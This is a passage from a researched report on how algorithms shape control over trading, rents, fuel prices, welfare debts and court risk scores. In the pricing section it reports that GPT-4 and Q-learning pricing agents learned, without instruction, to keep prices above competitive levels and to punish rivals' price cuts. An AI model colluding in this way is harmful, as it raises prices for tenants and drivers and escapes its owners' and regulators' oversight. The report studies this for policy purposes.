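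Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders in a mathematical model of this kind with programs that learn by trial and error. In each round, the programs receive private information about an asset's value and choose how much to trade. Other traders place random orders, and the price depends on the total, so no program can see directly what another has ordered. The programs use Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how well each choice pays. In simplified form, the program updates its estimate after each round as follows:

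new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × latest result

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. The full version also counts the profits that the program can expect in later rounds.

The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they came to earn profits above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues identify two ways this happens. In the first, the programs learn to trade cautiously and to respond to an unusual price with a period of aggressive trading, which makes cheating unprofitable. This works only when there is little enough random trading that the programs can detect cheating from the price.

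The second is a shared flaw in how they learn. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average and a small one earns 8, and a is 0.1. If a large order happens to lose 100, the program's estimate for large orders falls from 10 to −1. It switches to small orders and may never correct the estimate. If the large order instead earns 120, the estimate rises to 21, but the program keeps placing large orders and the estimate drifts back towards 10. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect. Programs with this flaw all become too cautious, and each profits from the others' caution.

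Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, which means a secret agreement, because the Wharton paper rules out any agreement or intent. The objection to the word is fair, but the sellers in the example lose the same amount whether or not the buyers agreed. The lack of an agreement also makes the problem harder to correct, because competition law mostly targets agreements. The same difficulty arises when software sets rents and fuel prices.

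The simulations are weak evidence about real markets. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, says that the programs play an infinitely repeated game and that the results describe their behaviour after their learning has stabilised. Real markets keep changing, firms use different methods, and a newcomer could profit by trading more aggressively than the incumbents. Dou and colleagues show that learning programs can reach this outcome unaided, but not that any have done so on an exchange.

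### AI agents and shared models

The programs behind the accidents of 2010 and 2012 followed fixed instructions. AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of actions by themselves, could also choose the trading strategy. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June speech, *Agents of change*, that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

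Regulators worry most about herding, in which many firms buy or sell at the same time because their systems react alike. Herding becomes more likely if firms depend on the same few suppliers. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) notes that some technology companies now provide both AI models and the computing power to run them. The board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found that financial firms were adopting generative AI cautiously and apparently made little use of it in critical functions.

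Herding could also make trading halts less effective. The five-second pause in 2010 worked because it gave traders time to look at the low price, and some decided to buy. If most firms asked the same model what to do, they might all get advice to sell, and get it again when trading resumed, leaving too few buyers for the market to recover.

Few authorities would detect this in advance. In an early 2025 Financial Stability Board survey of its members, which received 28 responses, only a limited number of the authorities collected data on whether AI was making firms' trades move together. In April 2026 the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and said it would test for herding that could amplify a sell-off (Insurance Journal, 2026). It is simulating markets of AI agents with the German central bank and the Bank for International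 Settlements to learn which features of the agents' design cause herding.

Breeden also raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She doubted that a person could approve everything an agent does, and said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". According to a news report carried by Euronext, the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient, so the speech suggested a change of position.

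In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026) also proposed twelve practices for financial firms that adopt AI. In October it called for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Such triggers would let the agent make routine trades alone and require a person to approve the few that could do serious damage. They would do little against herding, because each firm's trades could stay below its own trigger while the combined trades caused a crash.

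### Control over trades and control over rules

| Test | Stock and futures trading |
|---|---|
| Override | People seldom reverse single trades, but firms can switch off their programs and regulators can order them to. |
| Time | Nobody can judge each order, but halts give people minutes to think after a large price move. |
| Options | Investors choose from a menu of algorithms that brokers provide, and people set the risk limits. |
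| Appeal | Exchanges can cancel a trade, but only if the price was far from normal. |
| Return | A firm can do without one program, but people could not handle today's volume of orders by hand. |
| Response | Exchanges changed their rules within weeks of the flash crash, and the machines followed them. |

On this evidence, people have mostly moved their control from single trades to the rules that govern trading. They gave up decisions that no human could make in a fraction of a second, and after 2010 they took more control over the conditions in which machines make those decisions. The clearest failure is that people can no longer go back to running the market themselves. They can still change how it works, but the practical alternative to today's programs is simpler or slower programs.

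Rules also preserve human control only while someone keeps them up to date. When ASIC reviewed its futures rules in 2025, it had not substantively changed the ones on trading systems for more than 15 years. Its limited powers to give firms directions concerned their connections to exchange "terminals", the last of which had disappeared from Australia's main futures market in 2017, so for eight years part of its authority had applied to machines that no longer existed. ASIC could still respond, and it proposed to replace the rules.

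People would depend more on those rules with AI agents, because the agents could take over the choice of strategy, which people have so far kept. A pension fund could still tell an agent to avoid tobacco companies or to limit its losses, and an exchange could still halt trading. But if the fund's managers could not tell why the agent preferred one company to another, they would have little basis for changing its choice, so they could block particular trades but not direct where their members' savings went.

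## Rents and fuel prices set by software

The trading programs that Dou and colleagues simulated learned to trade less aggressively without any agreement to do so. Landlords and petrol stations now use software that could affect prices in a similar way, and some of the evidence comes from real tenants and drivers.

### How the software reaches a price

RealPage, a Texas company, estimates that it controls at least 80% of the American market for software that prices rented flats. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), which contains its complaint against the company and six landlords, describes how the main product worked. RealPage trained a model on millions of signed leases, rental applications and visits by prospective tenants. Every night, the software then recommended a rent for each floor plan, a group of similar flats such as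 a building's one-bedroom units. Once the landlord had settled that rent, the software adjusted it for each flat, based on factors such as the view and how long the flat had been empty.

Suppose a landlord charges $2,000 for one-bedroom flats and aims to sign ten leases this month. If eight tenants sign in the first fortnight, the software searches for a higher rent at which the last two flats would still fill. It estimates how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each rent, partly from what tenants pay in similar buildings nearby. Even if the landlord is signing leases on schedule, the software recommends raising the rent when rivals' rents go up.

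When the recommendation arrives each morning, the manager can accept it, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one.

People are usually less involved in setting petrol prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) reports that, according to developers, their programs learn from past prices, sales and costs, then keep adjusting prices as new sales figures come in. The developers also say a large majority of their customers let the programs run without human intervention.

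### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that used it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from price records. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, explain that a station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed most sharply within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market.

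Stations that adopted the software might have earned more anyway, for example if they bought it when business was already improving. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may help its stations pay for new technology, and its decision should depend little on local conditions at any one station.

They found that adoption raised margins (the price of fuel minus what the station paid for it) by roughly 15%. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in areas where none had. If a station had been earning 8 cents a litre, that would add about 3 cents, or €1.50 on a 50-litre tank.

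The software seems to have produced this pattern by weakening competition. Better demand forecasts would not explain it, because they should also help a station with no rivals or one that adopts alone. After every station in an area had adopted, stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut immediately with one of their own, but no more likely to follow a rise.

Matching a rival's price cut immediately can keep prices high because it removes the reward for cutting. Suppose two fuel stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €100 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents a litre and takes 500 litres an hour of sales from the other, it earns €120 an hour. If the other station takes ten hours to match the cut, the first gains €200. If it takes three minutes, the first gains only €1, and both stations then earn €80 an hour.

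Stations that compete hard also match each other's prices, so quick responses alone do not prove collusion. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. They also could not observe whether neighbouring stations used the same program. The supplier of a shared program might have coordinated the stations, while different programs may have learned separately that price cuts are unprofitable.

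### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn this in a simulated market. They used the full version of Q-learning, the method in the trading simulation. Each program keeps a separate estimate for every price in every situation, where the situation is the set of prices that all the firms charged recently. After each round it updates one estimate, using not only the latest profit but the sum:

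latest profit + d × best estimate in the new situation

where d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on future profits. The last term allows a program to learn that a profitable price cut today leads to a worse situation tomorrow.

Suppose d is 0.95 and two programs each earn 10 a round by keeping prices high. Keeping them high forever is worth 200 to each program, because 10 + 0.95 × 200 = 200. A program that undercuts its rival earns 14 once. If the rival does not react, the cut is worth 14 + 0.95 × 200 = 204, so undercutting is profitable. If the rival responds with a few rounds of low prices, the value of the next situation falls to 190 and the cut is worth 14 + 0.95 × 190 = 194.5, less than the program would earn by keeping prices high.

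The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level, though somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one cut its price, the other punished it by temporarily cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This pattern is stronger evidence of collusive behaviour than high prices alone, which could come from programs that had failed to learn. Prices fell as Calvano and colleagues added competitors, but substantial collusion remained with three or four programs competing.

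These programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. A petrol station that changed its price ten times a day would take about 55 years to complete 200,000 rounds, although the programs began raising prices well before they finished learning.

Language models do not need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that its competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices, yet they quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

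The wording of the agents' instructions affected the prices they set. Fish and colleagues ran two versions 21 times each. One instructed agents to avoid anything that would undermine profitability, and the other stated that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. The first led to higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's, even though agents given that version also said, when asked, that lower prices sell more.

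The researchers then reset finished runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent set substantially higher prices, which suggests that reasoning about avoiding price wars helped push prices up. A 2026 version of the paper reports similar overall results with the newer GPT-5.2.

An owner who instructs a pricing agent therefore still sets its goal but may not foresee how the wording will affect its behavior. Many commercial pricing programs let firms set a minimum and maximum price, which limits the damage, but the agent could still avoid competing within that range. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

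### What the Justice Department alleged about RealPage

The case against RealPage concerned private data as well as software. Landlords used its two main pricing products for about three million flats, but RealPage had confidential records on more than 16 million, because customers of its other products also shared their data. The records included discounts, future vacancies and the rents tenants had agreed to pay, whereas public listings mostly show only asking rents.

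The Department of Justice alleged that the software used this data to calculate a market range for each floor plan, and that it would recommend rents above that range but never below it. If similar flats nearby rented for $1,800 to $2,200, the software might recommend $2,300 but not $1,700. If every landlord in an area followed its recommendations, none would undercut the cheapest building.

The complaint also described how RealPage made its recommendations harder to refuse. A manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to decline them one at a time, with a specific business reason for each. A RealPage adviser reviewed the reasons and took disagreements to the manager's superior. The software could also accept recommendations automatically, by default for changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week, so a $2,000 rent could reach $2,160 within a week without anyone reviewing it. RealPage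 trained its advisers to persuade landlords who did not want this feature to switch it on with a limit of 0%, so that they would later only have to raise the limit.

Between 2017 and mid-2023, more than 85% of final prices for new leases were within 5% of the software's recommendation, and nearly 60% were within 2.5%. Only 40–50% were within 1%. If only prices within 1% count as accepted recommendations, landlords overrode the software at least half the time, which suggests more human control than the wider ranges do.

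The second set of figures is also hard to interpret. If most recommendations differed from the previous day's rent by less than 5%, a manager who ignored the software and kept the same rent would usually have been within 5% of the recommendation too. On the other hand, rejecting a recommendation did not remove the software's influence. If a manager used a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, the software still used data on rivals' future vacancies to adjust the price of each flat.

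### How the case ended

RealPage never faced a full trial on these allegations. It settled with the federal government in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025), and a judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the terms of the RealPage judgment. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may not use rivals' private data when it calculates a rent, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least a year old and not come from active leases. It may not impede landlords who want to override a recommendation. Landlords must set their own limits for accepting recommendations automatically, and the software must be able to go as far below the market range as above it. The judgment lasts up to seven years, with an outside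 monitor for at least the first three.

One critic in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* said the settlement gives algorithmic price-fixing "a green light". The German study lends this worry some support, because petrol stations' margins rose even though all prices were public. Removing private data may therefore not be enough to restore competition, though it should matter more for rents, which are harder to observe than petrol prices.

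Tenants who sued separately received settlements of nearly $360 million, which a federal court in Tennessee approved (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). According to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, the settlements prevent five attorneys general from claiming damages for their residents, but the five can still seek fines and court orders. North Carolina's own case was also continuing when WSOC-TV reported the approval.

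### Did owners collude, or did they lose control?

Owners may have used the software to collude, in which case people controlled rents throughout and used that control against tenants. Or owners may have lost control of pricing, so that rents followed the software's recommendations whatever the owners preferred. Only the second explanation involves a loss of human authority within the companies.

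Much of the complaint supports the first explanation. It alleges that in 2020 a director at Camden, a large landlord, collected confidential information from at least four competitors, and that Camden then raised a cap on its renewal increases to match the gains of one of them. People set that cap and changed it when they wanted to. Declining a recommendation was also harder for building managers than for owners, because disputes went to a superior who worked for the landlord. This moved control from building managers to head office rather than to the software.

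The second explanation may still fit some landlords, especially those who widened the automatic limits and stopped checking. Such cases are hard to detect because the software mostly gave owners what they wanted, and an owner pleased with rising revenue will leave it on whether or not they could still redirect it.

The most useful evidence would come from cases where owners wanted something other than what the software recommended. For example, if a landlord decided to fill an empty building by lowering rents, records could show how often its managers asked for a lower rent than the recommended one, and how often they got it. Managers could also write down their own price before seeing the recommendation, which would show how much it changed the rent they chose.

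The settlement offers a partial test because it bars RealPage from impeding managers who charge less than its software recommends. If managers begin to charge much less than recommended, the obstacles probably mattered. If rents stay close together because landlords exchange information in other ways, that would point to collusion. Rents alone could not answer the question, because the settlement requires RealPage to remove both the obstacles and the private data.

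Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test petrol stations' pricing programs in simulated markets before companies use them. If a program punished every price cut, investigators could ask whether the owner knew. An owner who knew and kept the program would have chosen high prices, while one who could not find out or change its behaviour would have lost some control.

### Owners keep more influence than their customers

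| Test | Rents and fuel prices |
|---|---|
| Override | Landlords often changed recommended rents, but usually by little. Most petrol stations reportedly let the software run alone. |
| Time | RealPage asked managers to review rents by 9:30 each morning. Station owners can set limits in advance but could not review every rapid price change. |
| Options | Landlords could enter any rent, but RealPage's alleged price floor kept low rents out of the recommendations. |
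| Appeal | Tenants and drivers can refuse a price, but they have no general right to make a person reconsider it. |
| Return | Owners could price by hand again, though more slowly and with less information. |
| Response | Owners can change the settings or the supplier. Customers' choices have less effect when every seller matches a price cut at once. |

Owners pass most of these tests, at least formally. Tenants and drivers do worse, and the Response test shows why. A driver who dislikes a price can go to another station, but this lowers prices only if some station expects to gain customers by charging less. When software removes that expectation, drivers can still choose where to buy, but their choices push prices down less. Tenants are even less able to refuse a price, because they need somewhere to live and moving is expensive.

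People outside the companies can still use the law to change the result. American tenants began suing RealPage in late 2022. About four years later, they had won compensation and the federal government had changed how the software works. They could do this because the landlords had agreements with RealPage and shared private data with it. German drivers would find this harder because, as Clark and Ershov point out, competition law in most countries lets a company adopt pricing software on its own, even if prices rise once its rivals do the same.

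## Welfare agencies in Australia and the Netherlands

People who live on a welfare payment can't switch to another agency, as tenants and drivers can sometimes switch companies, so they depend more on whether someone at the agency can overrule the software. In the 2010s, Australia and the Netherlands used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits, and both wrongly treated large numbers of people as debtors or fraudsters.

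### From caseworkers to system designers

Welfare officials used to decide cases one at a time, with wide discretion to judge how a rule applied to each person. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch officials once awarded student grants. The officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts and phoned students to ask how they were doing. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, or give nothing to a student who arrived at the office by car.

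Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. But a computer could print only decisions that fitted fixed categories, so officials had to standardise their assessments. By the early 1980s, officials could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, staff typed in students' forms and the computer decided. A person looked at a case only if the student objected.

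Dutch speeding fines changed faster. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Cameras and computers then began issuing fixed fines, and the law no longer allowed that reduction.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the people who design the systems, because they must decide what a vague legal term means when they turn it into code. A designer who misreads a rule affects everyone, not just one caseload as a caseworker would. The designers of the student-grant system, for example, built in a reading of the travel-expense rules that a court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliaments to check how agencies translate laws into software, agencies to publish their decision rules, and hardship clauses to allow exceptions when a result was plainly unjust.

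Automating student grants took about thirty years. Politicians approved the new laws and the spending on computers, but they never explicitly debated whether they wanted the overall result. This is close to the process described by the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. The outcome was not all bad, because the new system treated students more consistently, without an official looking out of the window to see who had a car.

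### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn each fortnight. For years the Department of Human Services compared the income that recipients reported with what their employers had told the tax office, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details.

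The Australian scheme known as Robodebt treated the employer's figure as enough to establish a debt. It began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings. The software asked recipients to go online and explain the mismatch. If they did not reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year.

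Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar someone earns above $150 a fortnight. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives her an imaginary income of $1,000 in each. On that income, her benefit would have been:

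$500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $75

She owes nothing, but the software calculates that the agency overpaid her by $425 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of $5,525, and the department adds a 10% penalty.

Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. According to Austaxpolicy, it works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't line up and one tax record can mix months of study with months of work. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the government's data for the commission, had warned about averaging in 2017. He told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that" (*Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*).

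Recipients could in theory correct the figures, but only about 40% of them made contact in the 2015 pilots, and the department was writing to addresses that could be years out of date. Many who logged on confirmed the annual total because it was right, and nobody warned them what the software would do with it. Disputing a debt could require payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) concludes that the debts were effectively impossible for many people to contest.

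The department was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

People decided to remove the officers. Department staff conceived the scheme, and Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, approved its development. Cabinet adopted it in the 2015 budget. The scheme was meant to provide most of the savings in a package worth $1.7 billion over five years, and those savings depended on keeping staff out of most cases.

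### Why the warnings failed

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told Morrison that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely said that the way the government assessed income would not change. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) quotes the commission's finding that Morrison "chose not to inquire" why the legal warning had disappeared.

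Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. Its investigation, *Operation Myrtleford*, found that one official had intentionally misled the other department in 2015, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. It referred neither official for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

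The Ombudsman had opened an inquiry after many press reports of false debts and one of a young man's suicide. Officials supplied a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort, and handed over the 2014 advice only when the Ombudsman pressed for it. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman found technical faults but concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

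The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal decisions, overruled the software in a number of cases, cancelling debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The commission found that the department complied with each order but otherwise ignored the rulings. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level to settle the point of law, but did not. Few outsiders could see the pattern because the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions. People could win their appeals without changing how the software assessed anyone else.

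### How the courts ended it

In 2019 two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court. In the first, the department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, who said in September that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. That November, after a minister had announced the end of debts based only on averaging, the government settled the second case and the court declared that averaged data could not prove a debt.

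According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly $2,000 each. In 2020 it agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts.

Compensation took longer. A 2021 settlement paid about $112 million. The royal commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about whether it was, and claimants sought to reopen the case. In June 2026 Beach approved a further $475 million. People who repaid a false debt can take $1,750 without proving loss, or ask for an individual assessment. People close to someone who died can claim if a false debt contributed to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individual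 payments should start in mid-2028, nearly twelve years after the online system opened to the public.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to seek review and published rules that independent experts could examine. Bovens and Zouridis had proposed much the same two decades earlier. Australia still had no such framework in September 2026, according to independent MP Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), which sets out her attempt to create one. The government had announced in July that it would develop its own, as Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*.

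### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Unlike Robodebt, which calculated debts, the Dutch software selected suspects. The tax authority, which paid childcare benefits, used what Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls a risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors. The model adjusted its own scoring in response to past cases. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores.

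A model of this kind can lead officials to collect data that seems to confirm its predictions. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign families apply, and 10% of each group make a mistake. If officials check 500 of the foreign families and 100 of the Dutch ones, they will find about 50 mistakes in the first group and 10 in the second. A model that counts unchecked applications as correct will then wrongly estimate that foreign families make five times as many mistakes, and flag even more of them for checks.

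An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but Amnesty International found that the official had to assess them without any explanation of the score. The authority could stop a family's payments during an investigation, and for years it applied an all-or-nothing rule under which a small error could cost the family its entire benefit for the year.

Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes how Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children under six, received a bill for more than €100,000 from the Dutch tax authority in 2012 and took nine years to resolve it. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, mostly from low-income families, of fraud, and the scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

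Dutch authorities kept using this kind of scoring. Rotterdam used machine learning to rank welfare recipients by risk. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and found that people it flagged had lost some or all of their benefits, or faced large repayment demands, because of small errors. NL Times (2026) reported in May that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

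### Simple software was enough

Robodebt's main calculation was a division, and the Dutch model was a scoring tool far less capable than today's AI. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes that governments automated decisions before AI existed and can do so without it.

The Australian and Dutch cases weaken the claim that AI causes institutions to stop answering to people. In Australia, ministers wanted savings, officials hid a legal problem, and either could have stopped the scheme at any time. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families no matter how the authority selected them. Governments have also mistreated welfare recipients without using computers.

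Automation still made a difference, because it removed the need for officers' cooperation. Under the old method, the department could not raise a debt until an officer had investigated, and an officer who found nothing could close the file. This limited how many people the department could pursue, and it meant that an officer might notice a mistake in any of their cases. The royal commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The need for officers' cooperation was a form of implicit control, which even very basic software can remove.

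A more capable system might have avoided Robodebt's false debts, for example by detecting that someone had worked for only half the year. But it would not have given recipients any more power over the department, and its remaining errors could have been harder to prove than Robodebt's, which anyone could show with a payslip and a calculator.

### Whether human reviewers would help

Governments often respond to such failures by promising that a person will review what the software decides. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green thinks the promise can do harm, because it makes faulty algorithms seem safe and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them. Green proposes instead that an agency should have to justify using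 an algorithm at all, show evidence that its reviewers can do their job, and win public approval before using the algorithm.

Offices that automate only part of a decision may be especially prone to error. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when an expert system (a program that applies coded rules) supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when the system supported only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily.

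In experiments published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people in the Netherlands a prediction that other evidence contradicted. They told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In a study of 605 people, however, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. Two larger studies, one with 1,345 civil servants, also found no automation bias.

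The result contradicts Green less than it first seems to, because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust machines more than experts. An official who defers equally to both would still miss the machine's errors. In their second study, participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from a machine or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the childcare scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, how carefully officials review advice may depend on how recently something has gone wrong.

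### From applying rules to writing them

Bovens and Zouridis described human designers, but generative AI can now do part of their work. In June 2025 the American newsroom ProPublica reported that a government engineer had used a language model to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for possible cancellation. The program read only roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and it valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. The engineer said staff vetted the list.

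In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. A presenter had told staff that the model could do 80% to 90% of the work. Officials who edit a draft can correct what is in it, but they may not notice that the model left out an exception. The model would therefore have some control over which provisions officials consider, even if a person signed every rule.

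Australia may also let software make discretionary decisions about individual cases in its national disability insurance scheme. Barlow's *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns* describes a bill that would allow this. Earlier laws are thought to have allowed software to do only administrative calculations.

### Control at the top and at the counter

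| Test | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The software raised most debts without an officer. | Officials reviewed the riskiest applications but did not know why the model had chosen them. |
| Time | No officer judged most cases, so none had time to. | More time would have helped little without an explanation of the score. |
| Options | Officials kept averaging out of the proposal that Cabinet saw. | The model determined which families officials investigated. |
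| Appeal | The tribunal cancelled some debts, but the rule stayed the same. | A parent could spend years trying to correct a mistake. |
| Return | The department had reviewed files by hand until 2015 and could do so again. | Officials could assess applications without a score. |
| Response | Ministers could stop averaging at once, but recipients needed three years and a court case to make them do it. | The scandal brought down the government, but risk scoring continued elsewhere. |

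Both governments kept control of their software, but welfare recipients lost influence, because their complaints had previously reached an officer with some power to act on them. They regained some of that influence through the courts, which the welfare department could not overrule. The courts also had an exact standard to apply, because the law required actual fortnightly income, which averaging did not measure.

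A law that lets software exercise discretion would remove much of that standard. If the rule is that a person should receive "reasonable" support, a judge cannot find an error by redoing a calculation. The claimant would have to show that the software's judgement was unreasonable, and would need to know how the software reached it.

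## Courts that use risk scores and AI-drafted rulings

Australians got rid of their false debts by going to judges, who could overrule the welfare department. Courts can overrule many other institutions too, so if judges lost authority, people would also lose a way to correct those institutions. Some American judges have used statistical risk scores for more than twenty years, and judges in several countries have begun to use generative AI.

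### What a judge may do with a risk score

A risk score rates how likely someone is to offend again or miss a court date, based on what earlier defendants with similar records did. Judges use pretrial scores to decide who can wait for trial at home, and sentencing scores to help choose a punishment after conviction.

The best-known American ruling on sentencing scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included three high scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates people's risk of reoffending from one to ten. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The trial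 judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis objected that the company kept its formula secret, that the scores described groups and not him, and that they took his sex into account. The court rejected his appeal but limited how judges may use the scores. A Wisconsin judge may use a score to divert a low-risk offender from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community, and to set the conditions of supervision. The judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must include warnings about the secret formula, the group data, possible racial bias and the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin.

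These limits are difficult to enforce. A judge may use the score to decide whether someone can live safely in the community, but the usual alternative is prison, so the judge can end up using the score to decide on prison, which is forbidden. Loomis's judge said the sentence would have been the same without the scores, but nobody can check this because the judge had already seen them. *Assessing Risk*, an article in a journal for judges, notes that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

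Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the scores in about 10% of cases. Its example was a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision, who would score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence.

### How judges responded to the scores

In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Megan Stevenson found that the requirement changed how judges set bail but increased releases only slightly. Judges also gradually returned to their old habits. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky with Virginia and concluded that the effects of such tools depend heavily on how judges use them.

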